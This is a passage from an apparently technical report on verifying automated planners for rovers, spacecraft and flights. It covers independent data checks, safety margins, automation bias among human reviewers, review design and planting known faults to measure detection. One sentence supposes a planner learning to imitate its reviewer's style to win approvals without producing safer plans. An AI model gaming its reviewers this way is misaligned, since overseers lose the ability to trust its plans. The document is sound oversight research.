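The most direct remedy for a common cause is a separate source of data. After losing Hitomi, JAXA recommended that satellites without star-tracker data should use the measured direction of the Sun, the power from the solar panels or similar readings to detect a wrong orientation. These checks cause more false alarms, which is why JAXA had originally left out the Sun sensor. For a rover, engineers could give the checker its own table of limits, taken from the original test records rather than the planner's file. Someone then has to keep both tables up to date and investigate any difference. Correcting a difference can itself do harm, as it did on Mars Global Surveyor, where an attempt to make duplicate parameters match caused the damage. A team should decide beforehand which differences are large enough to need correcting.

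Independent teams can reduce shared mistakes, though Knight and Leveson's result means that nobody should multiply the teams' failure rates together. Two teams cost roughly twice as much as one, so it may be better value to duplicate only the most critical calculations. It may also be better to have each team work from the physical evidence, since a shared specification can pass its errors on to both. A vote is not always necessary when the two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever this happened. A parked rover can likewise wait while people resolve the disagreement, but a plant already in trouble may not be able to.

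Comparing predictions with telemetry can expose a wrong parameter after the plan begins. Mars Climate Orbiter calculated its own velocity changes correctly and sent them to Earth. NASA's board concluded that an early comparison with tracking data might have exposed the unit error, but the navigators didn't learn until long after launch that the orbiter sent these figures. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the ground file, they noticed a problem with it but relied on email instead of the formal anomaly-reporting process. A comparison needs an agreed threshold for action and a person responsible for explaining any difference above it.

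Telemetry also can't reveal an error in a value that the machine isn't using. The errors in Hitomi's thruster table and Mars Global Surveyor's emergency antenna direction had no effect until something else went wrong. Teams have to test such values before sending them, ideally by simulating the emergency in which the machine would need them.

### How large a margin should be

A margin allows for errors that the team knows about but cannot remove. Suppose an orbiter must stay at least 80 km above a planet. Its predicted altitude has two independent sources of error, with standard deviations of 12 km from the thrusters and 16 km from tracking. Their combined standard deviation is √(12² + 16²), or 20 km. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 3.09 standard deviations keeps the chance of dropping below 80 km to one in 1,000. The team therefore needs a margin of about 62 km and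 should aim for an altitude of about 142 km.

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If one cause always pushed both in the same direction and in proportion, their standard deviations would add up to 28 km and the margin would have to be about 87 km. The required margin also depends on the number of plans. A rover with a one-in-1,000 risk on each of 500 daily plans would have a 39% chance of breaking the limit at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a margin of about 4.1 standard deviations for each plan, and few teams have enough data to know whether a normal distribution is still accurate for such rare errors.

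This calculation doesn't work for blunders. Mars Climate Orbiter's target was 146 km above its lowest survivable altitude, but it arrived about 169 km below the target. A margin wide enough for every possible unit error would leave little room for useful work. There was some warning, because the predicted altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km in the final week and, an hour before arrival, to 110 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared one. Teams should therefore treat a shrinking margin as a reason to act, and plan the response in advance.

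Margins reduce the number of photographs taken, the distance driven or the amount produced, and an automated planner will often plan right up to them. A cautious driver might stop well before a limit, but stopping early only lowers the score of an optimiser that gains points for every extra metre. Engineers who set a margin for human planners should recalculate it before an optimiser takes over, since the old margin may have been adequate only because people were cautious.

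### Reviewing changes to the limits

Inadequately reviewed changes to stored values damaged both the Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor spacecraft. Teams should review a change to a constraint file at least as strictly as a plan, because one wrong limit can affect every plan that follows. JAXA now recommends that teams normally use only control values verified before launch, and test any others in a simulator before sending them. NASA's board recommended more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data.

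The programs that produce or read these files need the same care. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) describes how operators installed new ground software for Mars Global Surveyor a day early, without properly reviewing the effects. The new software was incompatible with the software on board, and the orbiter repeated an engine burn.

Better procedures seem to help. After command errors on four missions, JPL reviewed how it prepared and sent commands. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that nine resulting changes, including a clear and unique identifier for every command, lowered the error rate on later missions. Such procedures also take staff time, which can be scarce. The company supporting Hitomi was busy on the day it prepared the thruster table, and NASA had reduced Mars Global Surveyor's staff as the mission aged. NASA's board found no direct evidence that the staff cuts caused the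 spacecraft's loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

With little extra work, engineers can keep a set of plans that each break a different limit by a small amount, and run them through the checker after every change. If someone has accidentally disabled a limit, the plan that breaks it will pass. The engineers should work out the expected results by hand or from separate data, because a test generated from a faulty constraint file would contain the same error.

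## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Researchers have tested whether people catch planning faults by having pilots and airline dispatchers work with computer-generated plans that contained known faults. Any fault that a reviewer misses at sign-off may reach the machine.

A reviewer is supposed to contribute knowledge that the planner's model lacks, as Perseverance's drivers did at the sand ripples. Experts evaluating software that reroutes flights around storms have edited its suggestions to account for operational factors the software left out. A reviewer can also judge whether the plan pursues the right goal, for example whether a rock is worth a sol of driving.

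Sign-off also makes a named person answerable for the plan. MAPGEN's operators had to defend their plans at a meeting, which gave them a reason to reject plans they couldn't analyse. But the person who signs is responsible for the plan even if they noticed none of its faults. A reviewer's knowledge and judgement help only if they change what happens to a bad plan, which experiments can test.

### Planning a route around a storm

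Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan four simulated flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each worked with one of three versions of a planning tool, assigned at random, so there were ten pilots per version:

- **Sketching only:** the pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer calculated its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
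- **Search on request:** the pilot could also set the maximum turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a recommended route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

All three versions gave pilots access to the same weather data. The search's one serious weakness was that it treated the weather forecast as certain. The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to exploit this weakness. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, so these two might have merged across the aircraft's path. A western route was safer, although it had some turbulence. Pilots in every group could sketch that route, and the search would also find it if a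 pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Portland flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Albuquerque flight: chose the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

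So 10% of the pilots who only sketched chose the poor route, compared with 30% of those who could request a search and 40% of those who received a suggestion unasked. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the difference between designs as fourfold, but that ratio compares one pilot with four. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the route with either version, random assignment would still have produced a gap this large about 30% of the time. The evidence from the Portland flight is much stronger, because the differences between the groups' final routes were too large to attribute comfortably to chance.

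The pilots who accepted the poor suggestion had considered other routes. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several produced the western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to his choice. Considering an alternative is a weak safeguard if reviewers return to the recommended plan whenever they find a flaw in the alternative.

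Planning by hand didn't guarantee a good choice either. Only one of the pilots who sketched their own routes went east. He chose his route one waypoint at a time, moving away from the nearest storm at each step, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also said later that west was clearly better.

The flight from Portland to the Chicago area helps explain how a finished suggestion can weaken a review. A line of thunderstorms blocked the original route, and all 30 pilots went north of the storms. At one waypoint they could turn towards Chicago early, passing close to the forecast storms, or fly further before turning. Pilots who were sketching had to decide where to go next, so they zoomed in on that area and saw how close the early turn came to the storms. Some wondered aloud whether the storms might move further north than forecast, and six of the ten chose a more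 cautious route.

Eighteen of the other 20 pilots accepted the computer's route, which turned early. They mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the storms comfortably. They presumably knew too that forecasts can be wrong, but nothing in the task prompted them to consider this at the waypoint where it mattered. Both routes were reasonable, so these pilots did no harm. The researchers had not predicted the difference for this flight, because they too had not considered the forecast's uncertainty.

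Suggestions also had benefits. On a flight from Oakland to the Chicago area, strong headwinds made a southern diversion slower, but four of the ten sketching pilots chose it anyway. Three in that group hadn't looked at the winds. Their diversions used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern route, which 19 of the 20 pilots with a search tool chose. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went around the east side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route. Removing suggestions would therefore prevent some bad routes but lead to some wasteful ones.

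The Albuquerque flight tested pilots' judgement about goals. A northern route around an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east. Some pilots chose the faster route, while others chose to stay farther from the storm. Neither group was wrong, and a planner could not have chosen correctly for a pilot without data on how much risk that pilot would accept to save three minutes. Slightly more pilots went north when the computer suggested it, although the difference was small enough to be chance. If the difference was real, suggestions can influence reviewers' priorities as well as their reading of the facts.

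Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considered the two groups together. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's analysis can change how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push the person towards a poor decision. This is a problem for any team that keeps a person involved mainly to catch the planner's mistakes.

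The experiments are limited evidence about sign-off. The pilots were choosing a route for themselves, whereas a reviewer may only have to approve or refuse someone else's. Only one of the four flights came with a bad suggestion, so the 40% figure describes one difficult case, not a general error rate. The tool also dates from the early 1990s, long before language models could present a plan with a fluent explanation. But the concern is still current. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) links pilots' inappropriate reliance on AI to systems that deliver a complete recommendation and leave out the rest of the decision process. A rover planner that produces a finished route is designed the same way.

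### Conflicts that pilots approved

The pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment could ignore the computer. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied a stricter arrangement in which the automation needs a person's agreement before it acts. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on route, altitude and speed. The pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry out each proposed action.

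Every descent contained a different planted conflict. In some, the goals in the controller's clearance were incompatible, as a steep descent and a low speed can be. In others, the clearance made sense but the automation was going to implement it inappropriately. A pilot who noticed either kind could refuse the action or intervene.

In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots often failed to notice conflicts and let the automation go ahead, so they formally consented without fully understanding what they were agreeing to. They missed more conflicts under time pressure. They were particularly likely to miss faults in how the automation would implement the clearance, and did worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

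Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an unexpected automated change that pilots often fail to notice. When a crew enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers also delete the altitude limits along the approach, because those limits may no longer apply. In highly automated cockpits, pilots tend to check the indications that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. A pilot who expects the runway to change will look at the runway, find it correct and have no reason to look at the altitudes.

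People reviewing a revised plan could easily miss a fault that the revision introduced. Suppose a reviewer objects to one segment of a rover's drive, and the planner fixes it but also moves a heating period to make room. A reviewer who checks only that segment will approve a plan with a new fault. Such side effects may be more common with language models, which rewrite text freely, than with a solver that changes one variable at a time.

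People can have the right information in front of them and fail to use it. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers. A record that a reviewer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found what was wrong in it.

An entry can also be correct in one setting and dangerous in another. Olson describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew tried to set a gentle angle of descent, but the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. A reviewer who checked the digits without knowing the mode could have approved them.

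### How general is automation bias?

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error from automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as some pilots did on the Cheyenne flight. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. A reviewer who approves a bad plan because the checker flagged no problem makes an error of omission, even though signing the plan is an action.

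*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that experts as well as novices make both kinds of error, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that working in a team doesn't eliminate it. Layton and colleagues likewise found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance. A senior engineer's approval is therefore not necessarily better protection than a junior engineer's, although the senior engineer may know more about the machine.

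Experiments that compare different degrees of automation generally find that more automation improves routine performance and tends to reduce workload, but people know less about what is going on and perform worse when the automation fails. These harms seem most likely when the automation selects actions rather than only analysing information. A planner that proposes the whole drive therefore seems riskier than a program that displays the predicted battery charge, even if a person has to approve the plan.

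Researchers disagree about how far this trade-off applies to skilled staff in real workplaces. Many of the experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. When Jamieson and Skraaning tested trained operators in a highly realistic process-control simulation, their results conflicted with the expected trade-off. Critics said the study had too little statistical power to detect it and questioned the measurements. The disagreement is mainly about how large the effect is and when it occurs. The effect has appeared in professional pilots planning realistic flights, so a team would be unwise to assume that its own reviewers are immune.

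In everyday work, people turn down many automated suggestions. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, a route-planning program, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The airline evidently still found the program useful, since it then signed a multi-year contract. The trial is good evidence that experienced staff will refuse a computer's proposal when refusing is easy and the original plan is still available.

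A high rejection rate is not evidence that reviewers catch faults. A dispatcher might reject a safe route because it saves too little to justify changing the plan. A reviewer who rejected two-thirds of all plans at random would let about a third of the faulty ones through. Measuring detection requires knowing which proposals were faulty, and an acceptance rate does not include that information.

### What a reviewer adds after a checker

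Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are faulty. A constraint checker catches 18 of the faulty plans and rejects no sound ones, so 980 sound plans and two faulty ones go to human review. A careful reviewer detects 70% of faults, while one who relaxes because every plan arrives marked "passed" detects only 30%. Both question 5% of the sound plans.

| | Careful reviewer | Relaxed reviewer |
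|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans caught, on average | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Faulty plans approved, on average | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Sound plans questioned | 49 | 49 |

The relaxed reviewer lets through more than twice as many faulty plans, so automation bias reduces the value of the review. But in this example the checker is still well worth having. Without it, the careful reviewer would face all 20 faulty plans and, at the same 70% detection rate, would approve six. Even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only two if the checker had already removed the other 18.

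The 70% is also an assumption about faults that the checker has already missed. A person may easily spot some of these, such as a patch of loose sand that is obvious in a photograph. Others may come from a wrong number in a shared file, which the reviewer could be no more likely than the checker to notice. A team therefore cannot apply a detection rate measured on ordinary faults to the ones the checker misses.

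A good checker makes faults rare, which makes them harder to look for. In the example, the reviewer sees one faulty plan in every 491. Someone who reviews one plan a day would meet a faulty plan about once every 16 months. The reviewer would get little practice and almost no feedback, since a correct approval and a careless one usually have the same result. (The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited involved continuous watching, so the half-hour limit does not transfer directly to people who read one plan and then do something else.)

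The false alarms create a different pressure. The careful reviewer questions about 50 plans, and 49 of them turn out to be sound, so any one objection has less than a 3% chance of being right. If each objection takes half an hour to settle, the team spends about 25 hours on them, or 18 hours for every faulty plan caught. That is worthwhile if the fault would have destroyed a rover, but it will not feel worthwhile to colleagues who have sat through 30 groundless objections in a row. People commonly begin to ignore an alarm that is usually false, and reviewers can begin to ignore their own doubts in the same way.

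Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, can be used to estimate the downside of this. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious each plan is can be expressed as a number. For sound plans, the numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty plans, they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.17 and the same standard deviation. The reviewer questions every plan above some threshold. With a threshold of 1.64, the reviewer questions 5% of sound plans and 70% of faulty ones, which matches the careful reviewer's figures.

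Suppose the reviewer, tired of being wrong, raises the threshold to 2.33. Only 1% of sound plans now exceed it, so groundless objections drop from 49 to about ten. But the share of faulty plans detected drops from 70% to 44%, and the average number approved rises from 0.6 to 1.1. The reviewer examines the plans just as well as before and is only more reluctant to object.

The relaxed reviewer's problem is difficulty telling sound plans from faulty ones, rather than reluctance to object. In this model, someone who examined plans as well as the careful reviewer but objected so rarely that they caught only 30% of faults would question just three or four sound plans, whereas the relaxed reviewer questions 49. A reluctant reviewer may need colleagues who tolerate groundless objections, while an inattentive one needs a review that draws attention to the evidence. Counting objections alone won't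 identify the problem, since the careful and relaxed reviewers raise almost the same number.

### Should sign-off be mandatory?

Some organisations and laws require a person to approve or oversee what an algorithm proposes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

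The second criticism is more serious for automated planners, because it applies even if reviewers catch some faults. Suppose managers accept a cheaper planner, with 40 faulty plans in 1,000 instead of 20, because a person will sign off each plan. The checker still catches 90% of them and leaves four. The relaxed reviewer then approves 2.8 faulty plans on average, whereas the better planner would have let through two with the same checker and no reviewer. To make up for the worse planner, the reviewer would have to catch at least half of the faults that passed the checker. If nobody has measured the reviewer's detection rate, the managers can't know whether sign-off has made the operation safer or more dangerous.

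One reply is that review fails when organisations set it up badly, and can work where reviewers have time, information and the power to refuse. Some evidence supports each condition. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time. Perseverance's drivers improved Claude's route because they had better photographs of the ground. The Alaska Airlines dispatchers could reject a suggestion and keep their existing plan, and usually did. Many reviewers lack at least one of these. A controller who must answer within seconds, using the same data as the planner, while a supervisor asks about the delay, mostly serves as someone to blame if the plan fails.

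These conditions are probably necessary, but Layton and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't sufficient. Their pilots had roughly an hour and a half for four flights, could see all the weather data and could choose any route. Four out of ten in the automatic group still flew between the thunderstorms. The pilots also needed the tool and the procedure to present the plan in a way that made them look closely at the gap between the storms before they settled on a route.

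Green's argument also applies imperfectly to physical systems. He was concerned with governments' decisions, many of them about people, where it can be hard to establish afterwards whether a decision was right. It is much easier to tell whether a plan breaks a battery limit. Engineers can mix plans that would certainly break it with sound ones and count how many of the faulty plans a reviewer stops, so an operator of rovers or chemical plants has little excuse for not knowing the detection rate. Such a test would supply the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

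If the planner and checker stay the same, even the relaxed reviewer stops 0.6 of the two remaining faulty plans. Without sign-off, faults that only a person could recognise would go through, and nobody would have the job of asking whether the drive was worth making. There is therefore a good case for keeping a reviewer, provided that nobody accepts a worse planner or a weaker checker because the reviewer is there.

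## Designing the review so that faults can be found

The pilots who followed the computer's suggestion between the thunderstorms received a finished answer before they had worked on the problem. A team can change the order in which people and software contribute, choose what the reviewer sees, and test whether the reviewer notices faults. These changes use up time that the planner was supposed to save, so it matters how much each one helps.

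### A person plans and a program criticises

A critiquing system looks for faults in a plan that a person has made. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from hospital blood banks, where technologists look for antibodies that could make a transfusion dangerous. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose antigens (surface markers) the laboratory knows. If a cell carrying an antigen doesn't react, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody, and the technologist can rule that antibody out. But a weak antibody may not react with every cell that carries its antigen, so a technologist who rules antibodies out too readily can miss it.

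*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, posted online in 2020 but dating from the 1990s) describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis automatically when a technologist asked. The other left those parts to the technologist and criticised the work along the way. Technologists made 29% more errors with the automatic version. That figure could reflect a small number of errors, such as a rise from seven to nine, so the pilot is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

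The group's later experiment, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), included a case that the critic's knowledge did not fully cover. Technologists with the critic made no wrong identifications on the cases its knowledge did cover, and they still did better than a control group on the one it didn't. A gap in a planner's knowledge can produce a bad plan, which somebody then has to notice. A critic with the same gap makes no comment, and the person can still reason through the problem. However, people may take the lack of comment as approval, so a critic should list the limits it has tested. An engineer can then see, for example, that wheel slip is not on the list.

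A 2003 review by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence laboratory, distinguishes analytical critics from comparative ones. An analytical critic tests the person's plan against known constraints and can work with partial knowledge of the field. A comparative critic produces its own plan and reports how the person's differs. It can detect that a permissible plan is wasteful, but it also flags sound plans that differ from its own, sometimes without being able to explain why. People may respond by making their plans more like the computer's, which weakens the independence that made critiquing attractive.

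Strenzke and Schulte's *The MMP* combines the two approaches for a helicopter commander who also directs three drones. The commander enters the drones' tasks one at a time. One copy of a planner must keep those tasks and fill in whatever is missing, which shows whether the plan is feasible and whether the commander is falling behind schedule. A second copy searches for the best plan without using the commander's tasks. The assistant gives a short warning only if the commander's plan is infeasible, incomplete with little time left, or much worse than the second copy's. The commander can then ask for a proposal and accept or reject it.

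*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Strenzke, 2019) tested the system in full simulated missions with eight German army aviators, who considered its advice more useful than hindering. Eight people are too few for firm statistics, and people can like advice that doesn't reduce their errors. Both copies of the planner also use largely the same description of the mission, so neither would detect a limit missing from it.

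The main drawback of critiquing is that a person has to make the plan. A rover team that adopted a planner to halve its route-planning time won't want to draw every route by hand. It could ask a driver to make only the choice that depends most on judgement, such as which side of a sand field to pass, and let the planner fill in the waypoints and timings. Even a partial sketch might make the driver look closely at the ground, as sketching made pilots look closely at the storms.

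### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer can also make a judgement before seeing the planner's proposal. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

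*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

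| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, but people subject to forcing still did much worse than people who had never seen a suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67%, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately). A rover team that can tolerate losing a day's driving could accept this tradeoff.

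The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment isn't evidence that answering first is better than waiting or clicking. Fewer people followed wrong suggestions, but the drop was statistically significant only among those who said they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A team that chose its review software by a satisfaction survey could therefore pick a design with which reviewers catch fewer faults.

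Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This may be because a prediction of violence is hard to check even for someone who has stopped to think, whereas anyone can look for rice in a photograph. Forcing can give people a reason to use their own knowledge, but it doesn't give them any more knowledge with which to check a recommendation.

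Before opening a proposed rover plan, the reviewer could mark the worst-looking ground on the map and estimate the lowest charge the battery will reach. The estimate can be rough. If it differs from the planner's figure by more than, say, 50 Wh, the reviewer has to explain the difference before signing. Sometimes the explanation will be that the reviewer was wrong. This check takes much less time than planning the drive.

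### Displays that make checking easier

Explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation as hard to check as the plan will mostly make the plan more persuasive.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, when the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, it still gave figures for how much carbohydrate its replacement would save and how similar the flavours were, but for the wrong ingredient. The useful evidence was the list of ingredients the AI had recognised, because a person could compare it with the photograph. Another version of the display also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, but participants did no better with it than with the explanation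 alone.

A rover planner could report that its route avoids every boulder it has identified. This would be true even if the route went through boulders it had missed. The reviewer would learn more from seeing the identified boulders outlined on the original image, because any boulder without an outline would stand out.

For the battery, the most useful display is a curve of predicted charge with a line marking the minimum. In the earlier example, the 70-minute drive had margins of 25 Wh and ten minutes. A reviewer can't tell from these numbers which margin is tighter, but dividing each by the standard deviation of its prediction error makes them comparable. If those standard deviations are 20 Wh and two minutes, the battery margin is 1.25 standard deviations and the time margin is 5, so the display should put the battery first.

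It should also show what would use up the margin. Here the charge would reach the floor if the drive drew 171 W instead of 150 W, or if the rover started with 675 Wh instead of 700 Wh. A reviewer can compare both figures with recent telemetry, which isn't possible with a confidence score of 90%.

Software should check the many constraints that require no human judgment, because people cope badly with long lists of them. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (2021), Marquez and colleagues had fifteen novices build timelines in Playbook, a NASA tool with which astronauts can arrange their own schedules. The number and type of constraints both affected how quickly and how well the participants worked and how heavy they found the workload. The participants were making schedules, and reviewing a finished one may be easier.

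*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a display for a fighter pilot who supervises several drones. A bar shows the plan's expected chance of success, and smaller bars show the risk and how well the plan meets the mission's objectives. Icons turn from grey to yellow or red as timing, resources or aircraft safety deviate from the desired state, and the pilot can open an icon for details. If the planner proposes alternatives, the display shows them beside the current plan. In earlier simulator studies of similar displays, participants accurately identified abnormal states, but fighter pilots have yet to evaluate this one.

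A display like this should quickly draw attention to a problem the software has detected. A grey icon only means the software has found no deviation, so it can't help much with a hazard missing from the planner's model. An overall success rate could hide a violated hard constraint behind good scores elsewhere, so the battery minimum needs its own place on the screen.

The reviewer should also see every change since the last plan they examined, including changes nobody requested, such as the deleted altitude limits that Olson describes. Suppose a reviewer sent back a plan because the 90-minute drive would use too much battery. The new version has a shorter drive, but it also takes the photographs 20 minutes earlier and from a different place. The reviewer needs to consider whether the outcrop will be in shadow at that time.

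In *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions*, Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues describe software that records the reason for each activity in a plan. For example, a spacewalk may require an airlock check less than a day beforehand, and the plan may already contain a check for an arriving spacecraft. The software can reuse that check or add another. Reusing it saves work but ties the timing of the spacewalk to the spacecraft's arrival. The software keeps both versions, so a person can follow the consequences of the one it didn't choose. Kichkaylo and colleagues argue that waiting until the plan is complete to explain it is too late, because the plan is by then too complex to understand. Their paper presents the design but does not test whether it helps people find more faults.

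A good reason for rejecting an alternative includes something the reviewer can verify. The reviewer can check "an 80-minute drive would leave no battery margin" with simple arithmetic, whereas "the 70-minute drive offers a better balance" is only an endorsement. A language model can easily write either kind of reason, so the team has to specify which it wants.

### Planting known faults

Airport screeners seldom see a real bomb in an X-ray image, so threat image projection software adds stored images of weapons and explosives to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports and records a miss. These records let the airport measure performance, and screeners get regular practice and feedback.

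People can miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later attributed much of this to people becoming less willing to report a target, and found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback restored detection for a while. These searches lasted seconds, so the size of the effect may be quite different for someone who spends an hour reviewing a plan.

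In the earlier example, only two of 982 plans were faulty, and fewer than 3% of a careful reviewer's objections were right. Suppose the team added 50 plans with known faults, which would mean 50 extra reviews. If the reviewer still caught 70% of faults and questioned 49 sound plans, about 43% of the objections would be right. Colleagues might then be more patient with the mistaken objections, and the reviewer would have less reason to suppress a doubt.

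Measuring an individual reviewer's detection rate takes many planted faults. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 has an observed rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. At one planted fault every 20 days, collecting even those 20 results would take more than a year. A team could pool results from several reviewers or hold separate test sessions. People who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so test sessions are likely to overestimate their usual detection rate.

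The planted faults must also resemble the ones that reach the reviewer. If the constraint checker already rejects every plan that breaks the battery floor, planting one tests a skill the reviewer rarely needs. More useful examples include an outdated power figure, a starting position that is off by three metres, and a patch of sand visible in a photograph but absent from the hazard map. Shared errors are harder to imitate, because the team can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

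A plan with a planted fault could be disastrous if someone sent it to the rover. The software should keep these plans in a format that the transmission system can't accept, and reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that some plans contain planted faults, but not which ones. If managers use the scores mainly to punish reviewers, reviewers have a strong incentive to object to everything, so the team needs to count mistaken objections as well.

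### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Without planted faults, the easiest figure to collect is how often people accept the planner's proposals. Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied acceptance in the MUFASA experiments, in which air traffic controllers first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. The controllers later saw the same conflicts, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise them, with advice that supposedly came from a computer. Some of the advice was really the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution.

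The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they also rejected some of their own. Distrust of the computer may explain some of these rejections. People are also inconsistent, and many traffic conflicts have several good solutions, so a controller might have preferred a different one. A rejection for any of these reasons does not show that the controller found a fault. Because controllers accepted familiar solutions more often, a planner that learned to imitate its reviewer's style could win more approvals without producing safer plans.

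*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh et al., 2021) found that physicians' acceptance of machine-made plans can also change with the stakes. A radiotherapy plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while limiting the dose to nearby organs. Physicians compared human-made plans with plans from a machine-learning system, without being told which was which. They did this for 50 cases in a simulation phase and another 50 in which the chosen plan would treat a real patient.

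| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians judged the machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Physicians chose the machine's plan over the human one | 83% | 61% |

Physicians chose the machine's plans significantly less often once patients were to receive them, although they judged about as many acceptable as before. The comparison was blind, so dislike of plans labelled as machine-made can't explain the drop. The physicians may have examined the plans more carefully or given more weight to small risks. The two phases also involved different patients.

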